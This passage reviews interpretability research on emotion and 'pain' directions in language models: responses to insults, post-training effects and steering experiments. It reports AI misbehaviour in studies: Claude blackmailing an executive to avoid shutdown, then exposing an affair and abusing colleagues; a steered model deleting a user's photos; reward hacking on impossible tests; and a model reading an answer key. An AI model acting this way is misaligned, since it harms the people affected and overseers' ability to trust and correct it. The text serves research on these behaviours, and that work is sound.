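The nine attacks on Claude are too few to support general conclusions. Tagliabue and colleagues used a larger set of conversations to study their "pain" direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They derived the direction from sentences about injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. They don't claim that models feel pain, and this section looks at how the direction responds to insults.

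The researchers wrote 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. In eleven categories the user mistreats or pressures the model, for example with insults, rude criticism, threats of shutdown or gaslighting (making it doubt its own correct memory or judgement). In five others the user is suffering, and the remaining five are ordinary chats and requests. The researchers measured the model's activations at the last token before the reply and expressed them in standard deviations from the average over all 420 conversations.

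| Direction | Harm to the model | User suffering | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |

Pain was higher in all 25 models when the user mistreated the model than when the user was suffering. Fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. In 23 of the models, mistreatment also scored higher on pain than ordinary conversations did. Anger and insults averaged +0.64 on pain, below gaslighting (+0.85) and repeated rejection of the model's work (+0.72) but well above passive aggression (+0.08). Threats of shutdown produced much more fear (+0.70) than pain (+0.23), so a single "hostility" score might hide differences between kinds of hostile message.

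Mistreatment and suffering differ in vocabulary as well as in who gets hurt, so the researchers repeated the analysis with four sets of fixed word vectors, which ignore context. The gap between mistreatment and suffering was 1.03 in the language models but ranged from −0.44 to +0.30 with the word vectors, so word choice alone doesn't explain it.

The most useful control for hostility changes the target of the insult. The researchers changed "You're an idiot. A very polished idiot." to "I'm an idiot. A very polished idiot." and rewrote the other insults the same way, keeping the wording as close as they could.

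| Direction | Insults aimed at the model | The same insults aimed at the user | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.58 | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| Fear | +0.59 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.79 | +0.68 | −0.76 |

The researchers built the negative-emotion direction mainly from sentences about anger and disgust, and it hardly distinguishes insults aimed at the model from insults users aim at themselves. Its rise above ordinary conversations is 93% as large when users insult themselves as when they insult the model, compared with only 51% for the pain direction. Most open models therefore represent whether an insult is directed at them, or at least something closely related to it. This is better evidence than the attacks on Claude, because the insulting words are nearly the same in both conditions.

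Still, the pain direction isn't a clean hostility direction. It keeps about half of its rise when nobody attacks the model, and insults aimed at the model raise negative emotion even more than pain. Kind messages to the model, such as praise and compassion, scored −0.03 on the pain direction, well above the −0.35 for ordinary conversations. Measured from that baseline, kindness produced about 40% of the rise that mistreatment did:

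$$\frac{-0.03 - (-0.35)}{0.43 - (-0.35)} \approx 0.41$$

Any personal remark about the model might cause part of the response, as with anger deflection in Claude. The cause might also be less specific, since philosophical musings and creative requests scored about as high as the kind messages.

### Whose harm is it?

The pain direction could represent harm to the assistant specifically, or harm to whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user, and measuring activations just before the user's reply. Mistreatment of the user still scored +0.46, and the assistant's suffering scored −0.52. Giving the next speaker a different identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot, also made little difference.

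The gap between mistreatment and suffering shrank much more when the researchers presented the same lines as dialogue between characters in a book, which made the model neither the target of the insult nor the next speaker. In the typical model's raw activations, only 22% of the gap remained, although this framing also roughly halved the variation along every direction they tested.

This fits the finding that Claude's emotion vectors depend on who is speaking rather than on who is the assistant. A model may process an insult to the assistant much as it would process an insult to any character whose reply it's about to write. That would help explain why a model can stay calm as an assistant and also write a furious driver in a parking dispute. It would represent being attacked in the same way in both cases, but the characters would respond differently. The evidence is tentative, though, because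 it's unclear whether the models fully took on the identities they were given, and Tagliabue and colleagues don't consider any of their identity tests conclusive.

### Does the pain direction affect replies to insults?

To test whether the pain direction affects replies, the researchers altered the models' weights so that no layer could write along it. They ran the altered models on the 100 conversations from the five categories with the highest pain scores, including anger and insults. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before.

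The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model. After the researchers removed both versions of its pain direction (one from templated sentences and one from freer writing), it responded to hostility as if it were a joke in 26 of 100 conversations. When told that it thinks and feels nothing, for example, it answered "That's a good one!" It did this in no conversations after they removed the direction for fear, the one for negative emotion or a random one. The pain direction seems to help this small model recognise that an attack is serious.

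For the other 24, the result is consistent with the models representing mistreatment but not using this representation in their replies. It doesn't prove this, because most of the models already agreed with the hostile user or recited that an AI has no feelings, which left little distress or anger to remove. The models may also represent the same information in other directions.

On neutral sentences, adding increasing amounts of the pain direction made all 25 models produce statements of distress and then of worthlessness, such as "I am a failure". This looks more like the self-blame some models show under pressure than like retaliation, though base models occasionally insulted the reader with lines such as "you are a liar".

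In a separate experiment, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B had to press one of two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. Without steering, the model never chose deletion. With the pain direction added, it chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% for random directions of the same length.

That doesn't mean insults make the model vindictive. Steered models also chose to delete their own weights. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model often named the harmful button both times. In 140 conversations where users insulted, dismissed or gaslighted the unsteered model, it chose the harmful button in none of its 560 first choices. Those conversations activate the pain direction without steering, but evidently not in a way that leads to the same behaviour. Steering worked only within a narrow range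 of strengths, and halving the strength left most choices almost unchanged. Deleting photos is an extreme act, so this result leaves open whether insults could make a reply slightly colder.

### How post-training changes the emotion vectors

Claude's calm replies to attacks might result from its post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and final versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a mix of neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. They measured the same emotion vectors in both versions at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins.

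| Vector | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Sorry | 0.0063 | 0.0175 | +0.0113 |
| Angry | −0.0166 | −0.0159 | +0.0007 |
| Hostile | −0.0065 | −0.0148 | −0.0082 |
| Vindictive | −0.0108 | −0.0338 | −0.0230 |
| Playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

The values are cosines between the activations and each emotion vector. Overall, the activations shifted away from expressive emotions of every kind and towards subdued ones such as "brooding" and "gloomy". "Spiteful" fell more than any of the other 170 emotions, but "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" fell nearly as much, and "angry" hardly changed. Training against retaliation alone probably wouldn't explain this pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged both gushing enthusiasm and defensive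 hostility.

The shift was also much the same whatever the prompt. Across emotions, the changes on neutral prompts correlated with those on difficult prompts at r = 0.90, though they were somewhat larger on the difficult ones. Post-training therefore seems to have made Claude more subdued in general. These averages can't tell us whether it also changed how Claude responds to insults in particular. To measure that, a researcher would compare the effect of an insult on an activation $a$ in the two versions:

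$$\Delta = (a^{\text{final}}_{\text{insult}} - a^{\text{final}}_{\text{neutral}}) - (a^{\text{base}}_{\text{insult}} - a^{\text{base}}_{\text{neutral}})$$

If "spiteful" rises by 0.02 after an insult in both the base model and the final one, $\Delta$ is zero, and post-training has only lowered its level before the insult. If it rises by 0.02 in the base model and not at all in the final one, $\Delta$ is −0.02, and post-training has weakened the reaction to the insult.

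The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model. The researchers consider this reasonable because steering with the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors shifted both versions' preferences in the same direction. A lower value for "spiteful" at the colon after "Assistant" could also reflect a politer reply that the model has already planned. Showing that the lower value helps keep the reply polite would require an intervention.

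In all 11 base models among the 25 open models, mistreatment of the next speaker scored higher on the pain direction than the other speaker's suffering. Models apparently learn from ordinary text to represent being the target of an attack, before they are trained to respond politely, and post-training seems to leave that representation in place.

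## Does changing the model's picture of the user's anger change the reply?

The most direct test would be to add or remove the vector that represents the user's anger while the model replies to a user who stays hostile for several turns. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is a small experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent a friendly user as angry. Claude apologised, although the user had only said hello.

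### An apology for nothing

The whole prompt was "Hi, Claude." The researchers steered up to 50 tokens of the reply. For each of 12 emotions, they compared the present-speaker vector, which represents the assistant's own emotion, with the other-speaker vector, which represents the human's. They derived both vectors from activations on the assistant's words in the dialogues with randomly assigned emotions.

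Without steering, Claude asked how it could help. When steered with the other-speaker vector for anger, it replied, "I understand you're upset about the situation, and I apologize for the inconvenience." With the present-speaker vector for anger, it wrote a garbled line containing "wanna know what I'm gonna do?" twice, which sounds more like a threat. The contrast is clearer for fear, where the present-speaker vector made Claude plead for help and the other-speaker vector made it reassure the user.

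For each of the six emotions where steering had a clear effect, Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker vector.

| Other speaker's emotion | Closest present-speaker vectors (cosine) | Claude's steered reply to "Hi, Claude." |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | sorry 0.355, guilty 0.338, docile 0.332 | Apologises for an inconvenience |
| Afraid | valiant 0.268, paranoid 0.251, vigilant 0.219 | Tells the user they are safe |
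| Proud | amazed 0.293, surprised 0.293, thankful 0.271 | Asks how an interview went |
| Loving | grief-stricken 0.297, heartbroken 0.261, overwhelmed 0.230 | Mourns an unnamed woman |
| Nervous | impatient 0.331, grumpy 0.315, irritated 0.301 | Tells the user not to worry |
| Happy | astonished 0.304, disgusted 0.291, horrified 0.270 | Greets the user cheerfully |

The closest vectors match the reply for anger but not for nervousness. For nervousness, they are the vectors for impatience and grumpiness, but the steered reply was kind. An impatient, grumpy reply to a nervous user would probably make things worse, and the researchers mention this as a possible route to escalation. The cheerful reply for a happy speaker doesn't match its closest vectors either, so these vectors are a poor guide to what Claude will write.

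The tendency for an agitated other speaker to go with calmer present-speaker emotions comes from a comparison across all 171 emotions. Claude rated how intense each one is, and its ratings agreed well with published human ratings for the 45 emotions that had them (r = 0.90). For each other-speaker emotion $e$, the researchers then averaged the arousal $a_f$ of all the present-speaker emotions $f$, weighted by how similar the two vectors are:

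$$A(e) = \frac{\sum_f w_{ef}\, a_f}{\sum_f w_{ef}}$$

This average fell as the other speaker's arousal rose (r = −0.47), but there was almost no such relationship for valence. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may balance the other speaker's agitation with calm, as people often do. However, the correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variation between emotions, and it was calculated from angles between vectors rather than from Claude's replies.

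The steering result comes from one greeting, with one published reply per vector. Some of those replies make little sense. With the other-speaker vector for surprise, Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership, and with the one for guilt, it gave what look like instructions for a text adventure. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how often Claude apologises under heavy steering even without a vector for anger.

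The synthetic dialogues may also have contained too many apologetic assistants. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues, so this bias may still reflect how Claude expects such conversations to go. That's plausible, but it doesn't establish that the vector represents the user's anger.

### Recognised anger or a planned apology?

The apology has two possible explanations. The vector may represent that the user is angry, and later layers may use this to compute that an apology is appropriate. Or the vector may already encode the apology, in which case adding it makes Claude apologize without changing how Claude represents the user.

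The second explanation is plausible because the researchers made the vector by averaging activations over the assistant's words in dialogues with an angry human. The assistant's own emotion varied between dialogues, so averaging should remove most of its influence. But the assistant may apologize to a furious person whether it is jubilant or bored, and the vector would then still reflect the apology.

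Claude's reply also described the user as upset, which a plan to apologise wouldn't require on its own. This favours the first explanation a little, though "I understand you're upset" is a stock phrase in customer service. The replies to nervous and happy speakers favour it too. If the other-speaker vectors mainly contained planned reactions, and the closest present-speaker vectors showed what those reactions were, Claude should have been short-tempered with the nervous user.

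An obvious way to separate the explanations is to remove the "sorry" component from the vector and steer again. If $v$ is the vector for an angry other speaker and $s$ is the present-speaker vector for "sorry", both scaled to length 1, the remainder is

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot s)\,s, \qquad \|v_\perp\| = \sqrt{1 - 0.355^2} \approx 0.93$$

So the removal would leave 93% of the vector's length. If the apology disappeared even after the remainder was rescaled to full length, the small part removed must have been producing it. If Claude still apologised, the result would be harder to interpret, because "guilty", "docile" and "regretful" are also close to $v$ and could produce an apology. The researchers would then have to remove that whole group of directions. They should also steer with the removed part alone to see whether it is enough to produce an apology.

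A useful test would be to measure the "sorry" vector in later layers while steering with the remainder. If later layers respond to the user's anger, "sorry" should rise there even though the steering didn't add it. Deleting it in those layers should then stop the apology. Together, these results would show each step from recognised anger to apology.

Other tests could change the situation instead of the vector:

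| Test, with the vector for an angry other speaker added | If it represents the user's anger | If it contains a planned apology |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Claude how the user feels | "Angry" becomes more likely | Little change |
| Have Claude play a character who always insults angry people | The character becomes ruder | The character apologises |
| Have the user say they are angry with their landlord | Claude sympathises | Claude apologises for its own conduct |

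The role-play test may be the most informative, because the right response to an angry person depends on who is responding. A representation of the user's anger should therefore lead to different replies from different characters, whereas a planned apology should produce much the same reply whichever character the model plays.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied their steering vector to the tokens of Claude's reply, so it could affect Claude's choice of words directly. Changing only the activations on the user's message would avoid this. The user is the present speaker on those tokens, so the vector to add is the one for the present speaker's anger.

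*Interpretability of LLMs*, a small undated project, did something similar with sadness. It added a vector for a very sad user to the activations on a neutral message about an afternoon of sketching. The model replied that it couldn't offer consolation for "the loss of your sketches", though the user hadn't lost any. As with Claude's apology for an inconvenience, the steering added an emotion without a cause, and the model's reply included a made-up one. Because the vector was added to the user's message, this fits the idea that a model reacts to the emotion it attributes to the user. But it's a single example, and a sadness vector could also directly make words like "loss" more likely.

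### Editing other things a model infers about its user

Researchers were editing models' representations of users before they studied how models represent the other speaker's emotions. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat window that displayed what LLaMa2Chat-13B inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not emotions. The user could correct each value, and the system then steered the model's activations to match.

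The edits changed more than the tone of replies. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights before the edit. After the researchers set its picture of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Editing the model's picture of the user's anger might also change the content of an answer, so a study of tone should check whether the answer is still correct.

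Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, and the difference between them is relevant to Claude's apology. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation and used the activations at its last token. For the "control" probes, they used the activations at the last token of the user's own message, just before the model's answer. They then used each kind to steer the model's answers to 30 questions per attribute towards opposite values, such as adolescent and older adult, and had GPT-4 match each answer to its value.

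| Attribute | Reading accuracy: reading probe | Reading accuracy: control probe | Steering success: reading probe | Steering success: control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes identified the user's attributes slightly better, but the control probes steered replies better on all four attributes, succeeding on about 117 of 120 questions compared with about 105 for the reading probes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes benefited from activations recorded during many different tasks. Activations just before an answer may also already contain part of the answer. If so, the directions that change replies best may work partly because they represent the planned reply. The same uncertainty applies to Claude's vector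 for an angry user.

A newer method addresses hostility more directly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the users in roughly 58,000 conversations. One question offered "hostile" as an interaction style, and another offered "angry" as an emotional state. They call each model's answer probabilities its beliefs about the user.

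They then trained two linear maps. The first, $A$, compresses the activation $h$ at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. The second, $B$, writes those numbers into a copy of the model that sees only the question:

$$u = A h, \qquad \tilde h_{\text{copy}} = h_{\text{copy}} + B u$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the copy gives the same answers as the model that was given the conversation. Since the copy isn't given the conversation, all its information about the user has to pass through $u$. To edit a belief, the researchers took the difference in means between two groups of users, such as hostile and conversational, and wrote it through $B$.

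| Model | Answers flipped: learned method | Ordinary difference-in-means | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

These figures cover all 13 attributes and measure answers to questions about the user, not replies to the user. Editing one attribute also changed answers about the others, flipping 37% of them in Llama.

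The spillover is a particular problem for hostility. The direction from "hostile" to "conversational" is nearly the same as the directions from "adversarial" to "benign" intent, from sceptical to trusting, and from low to high tolerance of errors. The average cosine among the four was 0.91. An edit meant to make the model represent a user as less hostile would therefore also make it represent the user's intent as more benign. Holmov and colleagues conclude that models organise these attributes along a single axis.

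Some of that overlap may come from the study's design. Just over half of the conversations were jailbreak prompts, in which an adversarial user may also seem hostile. Some of the questions about intent also used the word "abusive" in place of "adversarial", which is close to asking about hostility. The models might separate hostility from adversarial intent better on a dataset that included rude users with harmless requests and polite users with harmful ones.

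The overlap matters because the intent direction affects refusals. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% when the researchers made the user's intent seem benign. Steering in random directions and changing the user's gender each lowered refusals to 87%, so about 11 of the 36 percentage points could come from steering of any kind, and the other 25 seem specific to intent. The test did not change the model's representation of the user's anger. But because the two directions are so similar, an attempt to stop a model from overreacting to rude users could also make it more likely to help dangerous ones.

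In the same work, probes trained on artificial conversations that open with a plain statement, such as "I don't have much money", scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar conversations (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). On natural conversations they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, not far above the chance level of 0.34. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, because the model's own description of the user was taken as the correct answer for natural conversations. Still, a vector from dialogues with a scripted angry person might work poorly on a real user whose anger shows in short, cold messages.

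Work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, gives some support for changing a model's picture of the user rather than changing the reply directly. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate what each user wanted, such as validation, emotional support or information. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so.

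Cheng and colleagues also steered directly with probes for sycophantic replies. This reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered the quality of the replies more. Their scores from a reward model, which rates reply quality, fell by up to 0.03, compared with at most 0.008 when the researchers changed the model's assumption about the user. If this carries over to hostility, changing how angry the user seems to the model could harm reply quality less than forcing a calmer tone.

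Cheng and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the assumptions help cause the sycophancy, but they warn that their directions may capture only language that accompanies an assumption. They predicted that steering towards one of the nine assumptions, "the user wants objectivity", would make replies more direct, but it made them more evasive. A direction can predict a rating well and still affect the reply in a way you wouldn't expect from its label.

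### Changing the emotion a model finds in a text

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tried to change which emotion a model perceives in a text while keeping the text's meaning. They found the main axes along which activations vary when the same neutral sentence is rewritten in different emotions. They then trained a small network for each target emotion. At selected layers, the network uses the activation's position on the top 40 axes to compute a shift, which it adds to the activation.

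The results for anger varied between models. The share of English texts labelled as angry rose from 21% to 58% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 100% in OLMo 2, and from 17% to 100% in Ministral. The method could also make the models label texts as neutral, which is closer to what someone would want when the text is an insult. The share labelled as neutral rose from 1% to 96% in Llama and reached 100% in the other two.

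The training directly rewarded the network for these results, by favoring changes that made the target emotion's name much more likely than any other emotion's when the model had to name one. A penalty for changing the final activations too much kept the meaning roughly intact. The network may therefore have learned to make the model answer "anger" without changing anything the model would use in a conversation.

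Reichman and colleagues' examples also involve rewriting a text rather than answering an angry person. In one, the writer of a tweet waited in a long line without feeling impatient. The steered version begins "Are you kidding me?!" and complains about the delay. More anger made the writing angrier here, whereas Claude apologised when its user seemed angrier. This is probably because Reichman and colleagues' anger direction represents anger in the text, and so the writer's anger, while the other-speaker vector represents the other person's. Someone who used a general anger direction to change how angry a user's message appears could end up changing the assistant's own tone.

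A model that labels the user's emotion differently won't necessarily reply differently either. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) used 353 spoken tasks to test eight models that accept speech. Each task had four versions, which combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. When the wording was frustrated, the models labelled 40 to 75% of the clips as frustrated. Yet with a neutral voice, frustrated wording changed their accuracy on the tasks by no more than 3.9 percentage points in either direction.

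When only the voice conveyed frustration, the models labelled at most 3.1% of clips as frustrated, while human listeners judged the voice correctly 65.3% of the time. In the two open models, a probe detected the frustrated voice with 67% and 69% accuracy in the part that processes audio, but with only 61% and 54% at the point where the model answers (guessing would give 50%). So information about a user's mood can be present in a model and mostly fade before it could affect the answer. Luo and colleagues didn't intervene on any of these activations, and the frustrated users never insulted the model. They measured whether the answers were right, so it remains unknown whether the tone changed.

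### A test with a user who is really hostile

Steering a model in a friendly conversation shows how representing the user as angry could affect the reply. To learn what that representation does when a user is actually angry, researchers would have to remove it during a hostile conversation. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, a recent study, reports a related experiment but not this test. Gemma 3 27B read an answer key 38 percentage points more often when users repeatedly rejected its answers. This effect occurred without steering, and the researchers' later fine-tuning was meant to lower the model's own frustration, not to change how it represented the user's anger.

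The scripts that Guey and colleagues used to study repeated abuse would suit the missing experiment well, since the task stays harmless while the user gets nastier. With an open model, it could go like this:

1. Run each script unchanged, along with a version in which a neutral user asks for the same work.
2. Run the hostile script again and delete the other-speaker anger direction from the activations throughout every reply.
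3. Run the neutral version again and add the direction.
4. Repeat both interventions with random directions and with the vector for a sad other speaker.
5. Count apologies, insults and refusals to continue, and check whether the work is still correct.

If the representation affects replies, deleting it should make replies to the hostile user more like replies to the neutral one, and adding it should make replies to the neutral user more like replies to the hostile one. The controls would show whether the effect is specific to anger. The vector should come from dialogues in which people are angry at the assistant, because anger in general is not the same as hostility toward the assistant.

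Deleting Claude's representation of the user's anger might not make its replies friendlier. If Claude does respond to agitation with calm, the deletion could remove the signal that keeps its reply gentle. The reply might then match the user's tone or become brisk. The deletion might also have no effect, because the insult is still in the conversation and attention heads can retrieve it in other forms. Blocking attention to the insult as well would help distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the representation doesn't affect the reply.

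Fixed scripts are also limited because the user's next message never depends on the model's reply. Researchers could use them to test whether removing the anger vector prevents an apology, but not whether the user would have calmed down. That would require users who respond to what the model writes.

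## Does steering the model's own anger or calm change how it escalates?

Adding a "hostile" or "angry" vector can make Claude abusive, and adding a "calm" one usually makes it gentler. But stronger steering doesn't always have a larger effect, and none of the experiments below test how a steered assistant replies to a user who is insulting it.

That gap matters because escalation is a comparison. Let $H(u, \alpha)$ be the average hostility of the replies to user $u$ when researchers steer at strength $\alpha$. Escalation is then

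$$E(\alpha) = H(\text{hostile}, \alpha) - H(\text{neutral}, \alpha)$$

Suppose an unsteered model scores 2 out of 10 with hostile users and 1 with neutral ones, so $E = 1$. If an anger vector raises the scores to 6 and 5, the model has become nastier to everyone, but $E$ is still 1. If it raises them to 8 and 5, $E$ is 3, and the model now reacts more strongly to hostility.

Researchers already have ways to measure $H$. *Gemma Needs Help* includes an automated auditor instructed to use condescension, personal attacks and gaslighting to provoke anger from the assistant itself, not from a character it plays. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* measures loss of composure with hostile users, and doesn't count calmly setting a boundary as a loss of composure. But the steering experiments measured other things, such as preferences, blackmail and refusals.

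### Adding hostility to a neutral request

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from their list of 64, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. At strength 0.5, the "hostile" vector lowered the scores of the steered activities by 303 points on average, and the "blissful" vector raised them by 212. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 303 points turns an even contest into one that the activity wins about 15% of the time:

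$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{303/400}} \approx 0.15$$

This effect may not be specific to hostility. How closely an emotion vector tracked Claude's preferences depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was (r = 0.76), so other unpleasant emotions would probably make activities less attractive too.

The researchers also asked Claude to describe some of the activities while they steered on the same words. One activity was explaining complex scientific concepts in simple terms. At strength 0.1 the description was normal. At 0.3 Claude began "You want me to 'dumb it down'? Fine." and accused the reader of ignorance and insecurity. At 0.5 it abandoned the subject and called the reader "a pathetic little worm".

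The steering that produced this apparent escalation was applied to the user's message, not to Claude's own turn. Vectors from the original stories mostly represent the emotion of whoever is speaking, so a "hostile" vector on the user's words could make Claude represent the user as hostile. The replies fit that reading, since they accuse the user of intimidation and threats that the user never made. At strength 0.5, Claude complained that the reader was trying to intimidate it. When the activity was defrauding elderly people, it wrote "You think you can come in here and threaten me?"

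If that reading is right, Claude retaliated against hostility that it wrongly attributed to the user, whereas it apologized when researchers added the other-speaker vector for anger. But the two experiments used different vectors at different positions. A simpler explanation is that attention carries the "hostile" signal from the steered words into the reply and makes hostile wording more likely there, no matter who is hostile. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could add the vector to the user's words and measure the activation of the other-speaker anger vector during the reply. The activation should rise only if Claude represents the user as hostile.

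Anger steering had a much milder effect in a test with the neutral question "What just happened?" At strength 0.5, Claude said it needed more context, put the word "THIS" in capitals and asked what the user wanted to know. The reply was curt but not abusive. When asked how it felt, Claude said it was "functioning properly right now". These tests steered at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the descriptions used a range of middle layers, so the same strength setting may have produced weaker steering here.

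Activation of the "hostile" vector predicted Claude's preferences about equally well across layers, but steering changed those preferences strongly only in the middle layers. A probe in a late layer would therefore have detected the relevant information where steering had little effect.

### Less harshness, more flattery

The closest thing to a measure of hostile replies is a harshness score, which rates unnecessary criticism or negativity. Sofroniew and colleagues measured both harshness and sycophancy on prompts where users make claims that are very unlikely to be true.

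Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" also made it harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one prompt, a frightened user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggests coincidence and proposes a test: paint something specific, date it and seal it in front of a witness. The steered replies, all at strength 0.1, differ a good deal:

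| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| More "loving" | Calls the paintings a gift and suggests painting sunrises |
| Less "loving" | Makes much the same argument as before, but more bluntly |
| Less "calm" | Swears, announces a mental breakdown and demands a psychiatrist in capitals |

The reply with calm taken away is aggressive, but it reads more like panic about the user's safety than like anger. A vector for low calm and a vector for anger could therefore both raise a harshness score while producing quite different replies.

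The user in this example is scared, not hostile, so the scores don't measure $H$ for hostile users. The trade-off could still matter a great deal with them. If a user angrily insists that a correct answer is wrong, the assistant can fail by insulting them or by giving in. Steering toward calm or loving might prevent the insult but make the assistant more likely to abandon the right answer. An evaluation that scored only politeness would count this as an improvement.

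I don't think the trade-off has to hold for every direction. Steering toward anger raised harshness without a consistent effect on sycophancy, so the two scores aren't opposite ends of one scale. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for honest disagreement delivered warmly, which would require reducing sycophancy without raising harshness.

### Why more anger didn't mean more blackmail

The best evidence that the strength of steering matters comes from a blackmail test, in which Claude can threaten to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. In one scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time.

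| Steering in that scenario | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" +0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate" −0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" +0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" −0.05 | 66% |

By contrast, as steering toward anger increased, blackmail became more common up to a strength of about 0.025 and then less common. At 0.1, the steering led Claude in some transcripts to email the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. In one transcript it also abused several colleagues, including a man who had only sent a worried email.

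Blackmail requires both a wish to act against someone and enough restraint to keep their secret. If anger increases the first and destroys the second, the curve has to bend. Suppose Claude acts against the executive with probability $q$, and when it does, it keeps the secret as leverage with probability $r$. Blackmail then has probability $qr$ and public exposure $q(1-r)$. With some invented numbers:

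| Anger | $q$ | $r$ | Blackmail | Exposure | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27% | 3% | 30% |
| Small dose | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% | 12% | 60% |
| Large dose | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 72% | 90% |

In this example, the total for both kinds of hostile acts rises steadily, but blackmail peaks at the small dose. A researcher who counted only blackmail and compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that anger makes the model safer.

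Sofroniew and colleagues inferred the role of disrupted planning from reading transcripts. Some of the fall at high steering strengths could also occur because the text no longer makes much sense. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), steering strength had a far larger effect on how comprehensible people found the text than on how angry they found it (partial eta squared of 0.49 and 0.10). The figure for anger is low partly because it pools texts steered towards every emotion, including joy.

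The same problem would arise with replies to insults. Steering the model slightly toward anger might produce a well-aimed sarcastic remark, while steering it strongly might produce a rant or a refusal to continue. As steering increased, the number of sarcastic remarks would then rise and fall, even though the model was becoming steadily more hostile. So researchers need to test several steering strengths and record every kind of hostile reply.

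The blackmail is a response to the threat of being shut down, not escalation towards a hostile user. Claude's instruction is an automated message asking it to go through its inbox. The executive isn't the user and doesn't insult Claude, and another email praises Claude's work.

The results for other emotions also give little support to the idea that unpleasant feelings lead to hostile acts. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and Claude then made its threats coolly, with few moral doubts. Removing an assistant's nervousness to make it calmer could therefore also make it more ruthless.

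Steering can change a model's behavior without leaving a trace in the text. On programming tasks with impossible tests, increasing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of reward hacking (passing the tests by a trick instead of solving the task) from about 5% to about 70%. The steered transcript in the published example shows no desperation, so a filter that looks for emotional language would have missed the change.

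### One emotion or two axes?

Anger may be a mix of unpleasantness and agitation. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered the two separately in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models.

They began with short texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Each emotion's vector is the model's average activation on texts with that label minus its average on neutral texts. They then had each model rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to 1. Llama rated anger −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Finally, they found the main axes along which the 27 vectors differ. They combined these axes into one direction that best matched the valence ratings and another, at right angles to it, for arousal.

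The valence axis is better established than the arousal axis. Across 44,728 English words, a word's position on the valence axis correlated with human ratings at r = 0.71, compared with only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because a single word without context conveys little about agitation. Steering is better evidence for the arousal axis than these word ratings, since steering along it changed how intense the model's writing was but hardly affected how positive it was.

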